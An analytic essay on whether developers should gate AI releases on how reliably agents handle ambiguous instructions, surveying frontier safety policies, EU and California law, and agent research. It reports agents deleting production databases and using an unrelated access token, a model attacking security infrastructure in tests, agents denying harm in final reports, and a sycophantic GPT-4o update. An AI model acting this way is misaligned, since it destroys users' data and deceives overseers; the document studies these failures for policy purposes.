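# Should Reliability Under Ambiguity Be a Deployment Gate Alongside Dangerous Capabilities?

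## Deployment gates and reliability under ambiguity

A deployment gate is a condition that an AI system must meet before its developer releases it or gives it wider powers, with a stated consequence for falling short, such as a delay, a restriction or a refusal to release. An evaluation is not a gate if the developer will release the model whatever the score. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a gate. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), companies that sign the code commit to basing "go/no-go decisions" about development, release and use on whether the risks are acceptable.

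Deployment gates at the leading AI companies mostly concern dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the model-evaluation organisation METR, covers the policies of twelve companies. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. These thresholds most often concern cyberattack, automating AI research and help with biological weapons.

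Such a threshold works as an if-then rule. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) proposes that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer must delay deployment or development if it needs time to implement them. In its example on weapons of mass destruction, the tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person to the point of having a substantial chance of producing and releasing such a weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone who holds them run the model and remove its safeguards. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model.

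The ideal test would have novices try to build the weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run it. Developers instead use easier tests, such as chemistry and biology questions, and treat a poor score as evidence that the model is still far from the tripwire. They can also leave a buffer by adding safeguards when the tests suggest that the model is close to having the ability. A model that clearly lacks the ability passes, which the Carnegie Endowment considers an advantage because the rule lowers risk "without affecting models lacking the tripwire capability". This also means that the rule sets no condition on how a model behaves in ordinary work when a well-meaning user gives it an unclear instruction.

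### Capability, propensity and reliability

Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent, a system that can run commands as well as write text, to "remove the old staging database". A staging database is one a team uses to try out changes before they reach the live service. Two databases fit the description. The engineer means the one the team replaced last month. The other is older, but a colleague's nightly tests depend on it.

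Capability is what the agent is able to do, such as find the databases, connect with the right credentials and delete one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has the capability to do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Current coding agents can easily delete a database. The account works less well for "remove the database that the engineer means", because the agent does not know which database that is, however hard it tries.

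Propensity is what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. Of two equally skilled agents, one may delete the first match it finds while the other lists both candidates and asks. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers rubrics and test items for 28 propensities, including ultracrepidarianism, the habit of answering without the necessary information. It builds on a mathematical model that treats propensities differently from abilities. In the usual model of ability, the more a system's ability exceeds a task's difficulty, the more likely it is to succeed. For a propensity, each task has a lower bound b_l and an upper bound b_u, and a system whose level θ lies between them should succeed. Willingness to act without asking fits this model well, because an agent with too little of it asks the engineer about every temporary file,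 and one with too much deletes the colleague's database.

Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters for performance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that differences in propensity led to predictable differences in task performance between systems with similar capability profiles. Knowing a model's level of ultracrepidarianism, its tendency to answer beyond what it knows, made a difference to predictions on question sets where half the questions had no answer in the passage supplied. On other tasks, a given propensity may be irrelevant. The researchers used prompts to steer the models to different propensity levels, so the experiments are better evidence of how a propensity affects performance than of which propensities models have without that steering.

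Reliability is how dependably a model does the right thing. Outputs vary from run to run, so the same agent given the same instruction may ask for clarification on one run, delete the right database on another and delete the wrong one on a third. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety in the narrow sense of how bad the failures are. They argue that all four are independent of raw capability, so a highly capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one can be very reliable within its range.

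Consistency alone is not enough for the engineer. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that picks the wrong database every time has p = 0 and scores a perfect 1, while one that effectively chooses between the two databases at random has p = 0.5 and scores 0.

The two kinds of gate also call for different ways of scoring repeated runs. A single success in many attempts can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but an agent that usually succeeds can still lose a database in one failed run. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a measure for each purpose. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs, and pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. If an agent gets a task right 75% of the time, independently on each run, it has a 98% chance of at least one success in three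 runs and a 42% chance of three successes. Pass@k suits a search for a hidden ability, while pass^k is closer to what the engineer cares about.

### Underspecified instructions and shifting objectives

An underspecified instruction leaves unclear what to do, what to do it to, or what limits to observe. Its wording may be ambiguous or it may omit information, and either problem can affect the goal, the context or the constraints. Variations on the staging request illustrate these problems.

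| Part of the instruction | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Remove" could mean deleting the data or only disconnecting the database | "Deal with the staging database" names no operation |
| Context | "Old" fits two databases | The engineer does not mention the colleague's nightly tests |
| Constraints | "Keep anything important" leaves open which data qualify | The engineer does not say whether the backups should go too |

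Whether an instruction is underspecified depends on its context as well as its wording. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, distinguish linguistic ambiguity, which is a property of the words, from underspecification, which occurs when the request and the available context together don't determine one intended course of action. The engineer's sentence would be adequate if the company had only one staging database, or if a message ten minutes earlier had named the database. A test therefore has to control what the agent can see and look up, as well as what the user types. She and colleagues want to catch agents that act on one unjustified reading without asking. In their example, a user asks an agent to "handle" a payment request and the agent pays it, although the user might have wanted to reject the request or just hear about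 it.

A boundary violation is an action on the wrong object, or one broader than the user intended. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) scores the two separately as "wrong target" and "over-scope". Deleting a colleague's database is a wrong-target error, while deleting the right database along with a shared backup folder is over-scope. The paper cites a 2026 incident at the software company PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a staging task but acted on production instead, deleting the live database and its volume-level backups. This disrupted car-rental businesses that relied on the system.

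With a shifting objective, the agent may start from an adequate instruction, but then the user changes the goal, a new instruction contradicts it, or another goal gradually displaces it during the work. The engineer might write halfway through, "Actually, keep it until Friday." The agent might find a team rule against deletions during a release week. Or an agent whose task is to free enough disk space for one job might gradually start deleting whatever is large. Long-running agents raise a related worry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that an agent that retains information across sessions and keeps taking in outside material may no longer behave as it did when its operators approved it.

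### The model and its harness

A language model cannot delete anything by itself. It proposes a command, and the software around it, called the harness, runs the command and returns the result. This repeats until the task ends. The harness also supplies context, enforces permissions and determines whether the agent can ask the user a question.

The harness can change the outcome of the staging request without any change to the model. If it displays each database's owner and date of last use, the model may be able to work out which one the engineer means. If it doesn't let the model ask questions, the model can only guess or stop. If it holds credentials only for the retired database, any attempt to delete the other one fails. This is why Anthropic says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. A pass therefore applies only to the combination tested,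 and a new model or permission setting can invalidate it. This is a problem for a developer that sells access to a bare model, because it never sees most of the harnesses its customers build.

A harness can also require a person to confirm each action, but an engineer who has approved forty prompts in a morning may not notice that the next one names the wrong database. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. Many of those prompts were presumably for harmless actions, but Anthropic treated approval fatigue as a reason to offer a mode with fewer prompts.

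### Reliability when the function is not fixed

Engineering's settled definition of reliability fits this problem badly because it assumes that someone has specified the requirements in advance. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, adopts an international standard that defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. *ISO 25010*, a software quality standard, refers to "specified functions under specified conditions". These definitions suit a pump, because somebody writes down the required flow before the test begins, but the engineer who asks for the removal of the old staging database has not written down an equivalent requirement.

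Test designers usually try to remove ambiguity. Anthropic advises them to write tasks on which two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict, because ambiguity in a task adds noise to the results. That is sound advice for measuring whether an agent can fix a bug, but a test of reliability under ambiguity needs ambiguous tasks.

Another option is to keep the unclear instruction, privately choose one intended answer and mark the agent against it. tairc's essay *A Reliability Test for Ambiguous Instructions* objects that this rewards lucky guesses. The staging example supports the objection, because an agent that flips a coin would earn half marks for conduct that no engineer would tolerate.

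The more promising fix is to redefine the required function as staying within the user's intended goal and limits. The engineer never said which database to delete, but plainly did not want the agent to delete the wrong one. Reliability under ambiguity would then mean how dependably a system stays within that goal and those limits when the instruction is underspecified or the objective shifts. An agent can do this by looking up the missing fact, asking, proceeding on a stated assumption where a mistake would be easy to reverse, or stopping. tairc argues that the right choice depends on the size of the information gap, the consequence of a wrong assumption and the authority that the task carries.

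An agent that asks about everything does not meet that standard either. A clarification is a question to the user whose answer could supply the missing information or permission. "Do you mean the database you replaced last month, or the one the nightly tests use?" qualifies, while "Could you provide more detail?" barely does. When only one staging database exists, asking which one to remove wastes the engineer's time.

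The repair requires testers to decide for themselves what the imagined user intended and which mistakes are serious. tairc proposes that people who know the actual workflow settle both points before the test runs, so that nobody can fit the standard to the output afterwards. Such a requirement is still less exact than a pump's rated flow, but capability thresholds also rest on judgement. The Carnegie tripwire, for example, depends on what counts as a "substantial" chance of success.

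### Strong and weak forms of the proposal

The strong form of the proposal requires developers to test each system on underspecified instructions and shifting objectives, and to withhold any system that falls short of a pass mark, even if it has no dangerous capabilities. The pass mark sets the result the system must reach, taking the margin of error into account. This reverses the usual burden of evidence. A capability threshold permits release when a competent test finds nothing dangerous, whereas a strong reliability gate blocks release until tests show dependable behaviour, so a small or inconclusive test counts against release.

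A weaker form of the gate allows deployment but sets the system's autonomy according to its test result. An agent that fell short could still list the staging databases and draft the deletion command for the engineer to run, while an agent that passed could run the command itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* leans towards this approach, calling for release criteria that match a system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its setting and the scope of what it can do. It also makes the organisations that deploy agents responsible for deciding when to widen or restrict that autonomy.

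Many teams already do something similar without a formal rule. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on a survey and interviews, found that reliability was the main obstacle to deployment and that teams responded by restricting what their agents could do. Some agents had read-only access, and others worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment where rule-based checks came before any change to production. In 68% of cases, the agent took fewer than ten steps before a person stepped in. These findings suggest that limits on autonomy are workable, but opponents of a formal gate could argue that it is unnecessary because teams adopted the limits without one.

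The weakest form is disclosure only, in which the developer publishes the results and customers draw their own conclusions. This is not strictly a reliability gate, because even a very poor score would not block deployment. Disclosure takes little effort and could help a company choosing an agent for its own systems. It would have helped the car-rental businesses in the PocketOS incident less, because their supplier was the one using the agent.

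## What current safety policies make release depend on

OpenAI and Anthropic now examine how their most capable models tend to behave as well as what they can do, but neither has published a pass mark for how an agent handles an unclear instruction. Their formal release rules still start from dangerous capabilities and very large harms, and most of their requirements for a model's behaviour follow from those. European law comes closest to a general reliability requirement, though it applies only to certain uses of AI.

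### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold in biology, for example, if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Critical threshold covers routes to harm that have no ready precedent, such as helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. A model at that level needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and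 a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

The tests are meant to find the most a model can do, which METR lists among the common elements of company policies. They do not measure how often the model makes a bad choice in ordinary use.

OpenAI adds a risk to its tracked list only if it meets five criteria. The risk must have a plausible causal path to severe harm, and tests must be able to track that path. The harm must also be severe, impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. Misread instructions would meet some of these criteria. A vague request can plausibly lead an agent to delete a database, researchers can measure how often this happens, and the deletion is irreversible if it includes the backups. But the harm is not new, because people were deleting the wrong databases long before 2021. OpenAI also counts a harm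 as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It deliberately set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it leaves lesser harms to other parts of its safety work.

The framework includes propensities in a second list of risks, which OpenAI is still researching. One is the "ability and propensity" to undermine safeguards, for instance by deceiving overseers or planting weaknesses in safety code. OpenAI must show that its safeguards would still work against a model with this propensity only if the model has also reached High or Critical in a tracked area.

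In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation of its approach. The new framework has a much lower harm threshold, of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures reduce that risk. It also leans towards caution when the evidence is unclear, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

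A threshold of $1 billion still leaves out almost any database accident. Because it applies to a "single incident", it would not be met even if a widely used agent caused a thousand separate losses of $2 million each, for a total of $2 billion.

Loss of control looks more promising as a home for reliability under ambiguity, because OpenAI defines it partly as people's inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An agent that keeps acting on the wrong reading of its instructions is, in a modest sense, hard to direct reliably. The risk tiers take a different course, as they mostly describe abilities:

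- In the first tier, a model can reliably complete complex tasks with many steps, but falls short of expert humans. It deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios.
- In the second, it roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection.
- In the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control.

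Reliability therefore moves a model up the tiers. An agent that often loses track of what its user wants would tend to rank below a dependable one, because it would be worse at carrying out a long plan of its own. That ordering is reasonable for judging which models could escape control, but it means nobody can use the tiers to hold back an agent for being careless. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except those on self-improvement, and expects they may change substantially.

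### OpenAI's alignment checks since August 2026

OpenAI's practice has moved further than its written framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Another unreleased model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI then decided to revise its Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), most of the framework dates from December 2023, and the company no longer thought it fitted the systems it was building.

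OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out the interim changes. The company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, where alignment means making AI systems "behave as intended and responsive to human oversight". Read broadly, that definition includes reliability under ambiguity, since an agent that deletes a colleague's database has not behaved as the engineer intended.

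OpenAI's requirements for releasing Astra were narrower. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards had to cover severe cyber harm caused either by a malicious user or by the model taking unauthorised actions with no malicious user involved. The second requirement is a real change because it makes release depend on the model's behaviour as well as its ability. But OpenAI imposed it because Astra was so good at hacking, and would have had less reason to impose it on a less capable model that behaved worse.

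OpenAI reported two tests of this kind. In the first, an automatic reviewer rejected one of the agent's actions during an office-work task. The agent could then stop, look for a safer alternative, retry a similar command, or exploit a poor configuration to get around the reviewer. OpenAI counted the last two as failures, and Astra never tried to circumvent the reviewer. In the second, OpenAI gave the model very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. Astra never attempted this, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56% of tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards.

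Those are good results, but both tests contain a boundary that the model can recognise. In the first, the reviewer has just said no. The request to "remove the old staging database" contains no such warning, and the engineer does want the agent to delete something. An agent could respect every explicit restriction and still delete the wrong database.

Some of OpenAI's other tests come closer to what a reliability gate would measure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release on 3 September, mentions tests in realistic browsing and workplace settings that looked for destructive actions such as unauthorised transactions and data loss. Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take them. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. Tasks drawn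 from real work probably include some vague requests, so these results may well partly reflect reliability under ambiguity.

Both results compare Astra with its predecessor, though. Halving the number of flags is an improvement whatever the starting point, but a customer would also want to know how many there were. The overview gives no rate of data loss that would have stopped the release. A rule that required only improvement would also treat developers unequally, because it would be easier to pass for a company whose previous model was less reliable.

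The overview does mention one full gate, "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". By November OpenAI had extended the idea to later stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, with a review before each transition. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how outside assessors, including METR, have begun to examine the company's alignment tests and safeguards from within. The reviews between stages could hold back a model for mishandling unclear instructions if OpenAI tested for this and treated the result as disqualifying. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it does either without published tests and pass marks.

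The rules are still changing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration and is writing a framework to codify its practices. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), from early December, describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. A set of underspecified instructions would fit easily among the fixed tests.

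After release, automated detectors called classifiers also check Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task. OpenAI says users of ChatGPT or its coding tool may then have to review the action before the agent continues, while a task running through the programming interface stops. This monitoring could catch some bad guesses. It is less likely to catch the staging error, because the monitor would have to detect that the agent was deleting a different database from the one the engineer had authorised it to delete.

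### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's first scaling policy, published in 2023, worked much like the Carnegie Endowment's if-then rules. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a third version, which is still voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 has been in force since July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

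Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic made this change because, it argues, the world might be less safe if one developer paused while less careful developers carried on. It therefore recommends strict safety standards for everyone but does not promise to meet them if other developers don't.

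Anthropic now firmly commits to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace all of its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or that bring about a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, and it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In other cases, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to improve safety.

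One threshold in the policy does concern behaviour, that of misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. Anthropic calls it a "capability or usage threshold" because it depends partly on where people use the system. A system reaches it when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough of autonomous action and subterfuge to plausibly carry out sabotage. The sabotage would have to make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Anthropic mainly has in mind AI systems used inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety.

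For systems above this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that no such sabotage will happen. The argument may rest on the model's inability to sabotage anything unnoticed, on restrictions and monitoring, or on evidence that the model lacks the propensity to "deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". The rule is a useful precedent for a reliability gate, which would also need to consider usage and propensity. But it covers much less than a reliability gate would, because an agent that wrongly guesses which database an engineer meant has not deceived or sabotaged anyone.

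In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about has low expected harm, and that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Misalignment that emerges only in certain contexts is harder to rule out, so the company argues that its expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes.

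A habit of acting on unjustified guesses could count as known misalignment in this argument. It still would not block release if the expected catastrophic harm was low, as it plainly is for most mistaken deletions. Anthropic also considers catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use of its models than from use inside the company. That makes sense when the concern is that a model could corrupt its successors. A gate for reliability under ambiguity would have to put more emphasis on customers' use, because most users who give vague instructions are customers.

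In an earlier report on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists by ai.rud.is, notes that by August the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low". Such an increase has no automatic consequence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks.

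The timing of the reports also makes them an awkward gate for individual models. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, not with every release, although it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A new version with similar capabilities but worse behaviour would not require this analysis on capability grounds. Anthropic must get outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits a significant amount, or when the trust asks for it.

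Anthropic can still stop a release at its own discretion. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back "when something looks wrong". The difference between willing and required matters for a reliability gate too, because a company with discretion to pause can also decide not to, and a customer cannot know in advance what result would make it stop.

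### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows the same pattern. The third version, from September 2025, defines critical capability levels at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. These levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before external launch. For the most advanced AI research abilities, it also does so before large-scale internal use.

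The framework also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment, which focuses on instrumental reasoning, here meaning a model's ability to work out how to undermine human control. This is again an ability, and it has little to do with handling vague requests, since an agent that cannot scheme can still misread a request and delete the wrong database.

### OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update

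OpenAI once promised to block launches over ordinary behaviour. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and on 2 May it published an account of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

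The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in small trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. The company had to weigh the testers' unease against good test results, and it decided to release the update.

OpenAI promised to change its safety review so that problems with hallucination, deception, personality and reliability could block a launch. It also promised to block launches based on indirect measures or testers' judgement, even when trials with users looked good. Taken at face value, this is a reliability gate, because it covers ordinary behaviour, requires no dangerous capability and has a stated consequence. Allowing the company to block a launch on imperfect evidence also addresses the common objection that nobody can measure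 reliability well enough for such a gate.

Neither of OpenAI's published frameworks includes the promise. The second version of the Preparedness Framework came out ten days before the faulty update, so it could not have included the promise, and OpenAI has continued to apply that version's thresholds. The *Frontier Governance Framework* came a year later and would have been a natural place for it, but none of the four risk categories listed there covers everyday reliability. The nearest later measure is the alignment evaluation that can block internal use, but OpenAI presented it as part of its response to Astra's cyber capability.

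OpenAI may well apply the promise in its internal launch reviews. Still, the episode shows how a written pass mark could make a difference. The people who were uneasy about the update had no agreed result to cite against the several that supported launching it.

### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assess the same four large-scale risks that OpenAI lists in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and to consider what might cause them. The possible causes include a model's propensities, such as misalignment with human intent and a "lack of performance reliability". A signatory that finds an agent prone to bad guesses should therefore consider this when deciding whether to release it. But the code treats unreliability as a source of those large-scale risks, so guesses that could plausibly bring down a power grid would count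 in that decision, while guesses that destroy a few firms' records probably wouldn't.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is closer to a reliability gate. It applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses of AI in recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure. These systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from their interaction with people. An ambiguous instruction could reasonably count as one of these. Providers may not put a high-risk system on the market unless the system meets these requirements.

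However, the article sets no pass mark, and leaves what counts as "appropriate" to technical standards and the provider's own assessment. It also would not ordinarily apply to a coding agent that manages staging databases. The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU institutions have since moved to delay them until December 2027.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on their assessments when they release a new frontier model. OpenAI's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion come from the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be a crime, such as theft or extortion, if a person did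 it. SB 53 sets no performance standard for models, but it makes companies answerable for following their own frameworks. If a developer wrote a reliability gate into its framework, California would therefore have some means of enforcing it.

The United States has a voluntary federal scheme, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. They may concern who checks a release decision more than what the model must do to pass. OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory "capability-based" regulation, which suggests that it would prefer federal law to keep dangerous abilities as the trigger.

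| Policy | What triggers action | What is measured | Consequence of a bad result | Can failures on unclear instructions block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | High or Critical capability | Greatest ability in three areas | No deployment without adequate safeguards; at Critical, limits on development too | Not by themselves |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Risk of over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Mostly abilities, plus the strength of safeguards | No deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable | Only if they could cause harm on that scale |
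| OpenAI, stage-by-stage reviews | A move to staff use or external release | Alignment tests and monitoring | The review can stop the move | Possibly; no published pass mark |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 | Capability or high-stakes use | Abilities, propensities and safeguards | Leaders decide; firm duty to delay in two situations | Only at their discretion |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (third version) | Critical capability level | Mostly abilities | Safety case review before launch | Not by themselves |
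| OpenAI's 2025 promise on behaviour | Any launch | Tests, indirect measures and testers' judgement | Launch blocked | Yes, but absent from its published frameworks |
| EU code of practice | Large-scale risk | Abilities and propensities, including reliability | No go-ahead if the risk is unacceptable | Only if they contribute to such a risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk use | Accuracy, robustness and consistency | No lawful sale in the EU | Arguably, for high-risk systems |
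| California, SB 53 | Large developer with a frontier model | Whatever the developer's framework specifies | Penalties for breaking its own framework | Only if the framework includes them |
| White House Accord | Voluntary membership | Internal control standards due January 2027 | Not yet settled | Not yet known |

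## Whether capability thresholds miss harm from unclear instructions

A reliability gate is only worth adding if capability thresholds let some serious harm through. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. People give agents incomplete instructions.
2. Agents often act on those instructions when they should ask.
3. Some of the resulting actions are irreversible.
4. A test for dangerous abilities need not detect any of this.

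If all four are true, a developer could follow its capability policy exactly and still release an agent that destroys a customer's data because of a vague request.

### Incomplete instructions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers rarely describe a whole task at the start. They refine the request as they go, and often change direction when they see what the agent has produced. The researchers used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to its work, and kept 16,118 episodes. In 27% of these, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those misreadings, the request had left an important gap. In one example, the developer wanted pages to click through and the agent built an infinite scroll.

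Incomplete instructions are common and cause trouble, but other problems cause more. The agent misread incomplete instructions in about 12% of all episodes, while in 38% it violated a limit that the developer had stated explicitly. These shares are rough because the model's labels for the causes matched experts' labels only 72% of the time, and the logs don't include mistakes that developers fixed without comment.

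### Acting without asking

Higher stakes do little to make agents more cautious. Ji and colleagues gave five combinations of model and harness the same operations tasks, with instructions of varying clarity. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained, and in 64% when it would reach a shared or production system. Depending on the combination, 27% to 46% of all runs ended in a boundary violation. How often the agents asked the user a question varied widely, with one combination asking in 44.5% of runs and another in 1.7%.

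An agent may also fail to ask because it doesn't notice anything to ask about. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents as offline tests and ran five models on them. Nearly every test had a control version designed to remove only the hazard that the original report blamed, such as a test suite that wipes the live database. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, but in at most 1% of control runs. The researchers also had a model review 164 harmful runs by two of the models. It found that the agent never named the hazard in its own text before acting, although in 64 of the runs it had already read output that revealed the hazard.

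A warning sometimes helped. On the tests Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed most consistently, a note stating the hazard and its consequence reduced harm to one run in 40, while a note stating only the fact left it at 58% of runs. So agents often act when they should ask, but some first need to recognise that there is a problem. An evaluation that counted only clarifying questions would overlook an agent that could have avoided the harm by checking which database its tests used.

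### How unclear the instructions were in known incidents

The PocketOS incident of April 2026 was only partly a case of an unclear instruction, though it is often cited as one. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, says an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found mismatched credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume, which held the production database. Ji and colleagues treat this as underspecification because the user meant the work to stay in staging and the instruction did not enforce that limit.

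Crane complains that the agent broke its rules. The rule it quoted afterwards banned destructive "git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is a version-control tool, so on a literal reading the rule did not cover deleting a volume through a hosting company's interface, though any engineer would have understood that it ruled this out too. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An agent's own account of its mistakes is weak evidence, however. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs.

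By contrast, the instruction was clear when the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin tried out the software company Replit's coding agent in July 2025. He had told it not to change any code without permission, as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported, and the project was under a declared freeze. The agent still wiped data on more than 1,200 executives, according to Fortune (2025). It broke a clear rule, although an agent can do that without recognising it. In the reconstruction by Wang and colleagues, the agent deletes the data by running an ordinary test suite that shares the live database. The models they tested did this in about half of the runs.

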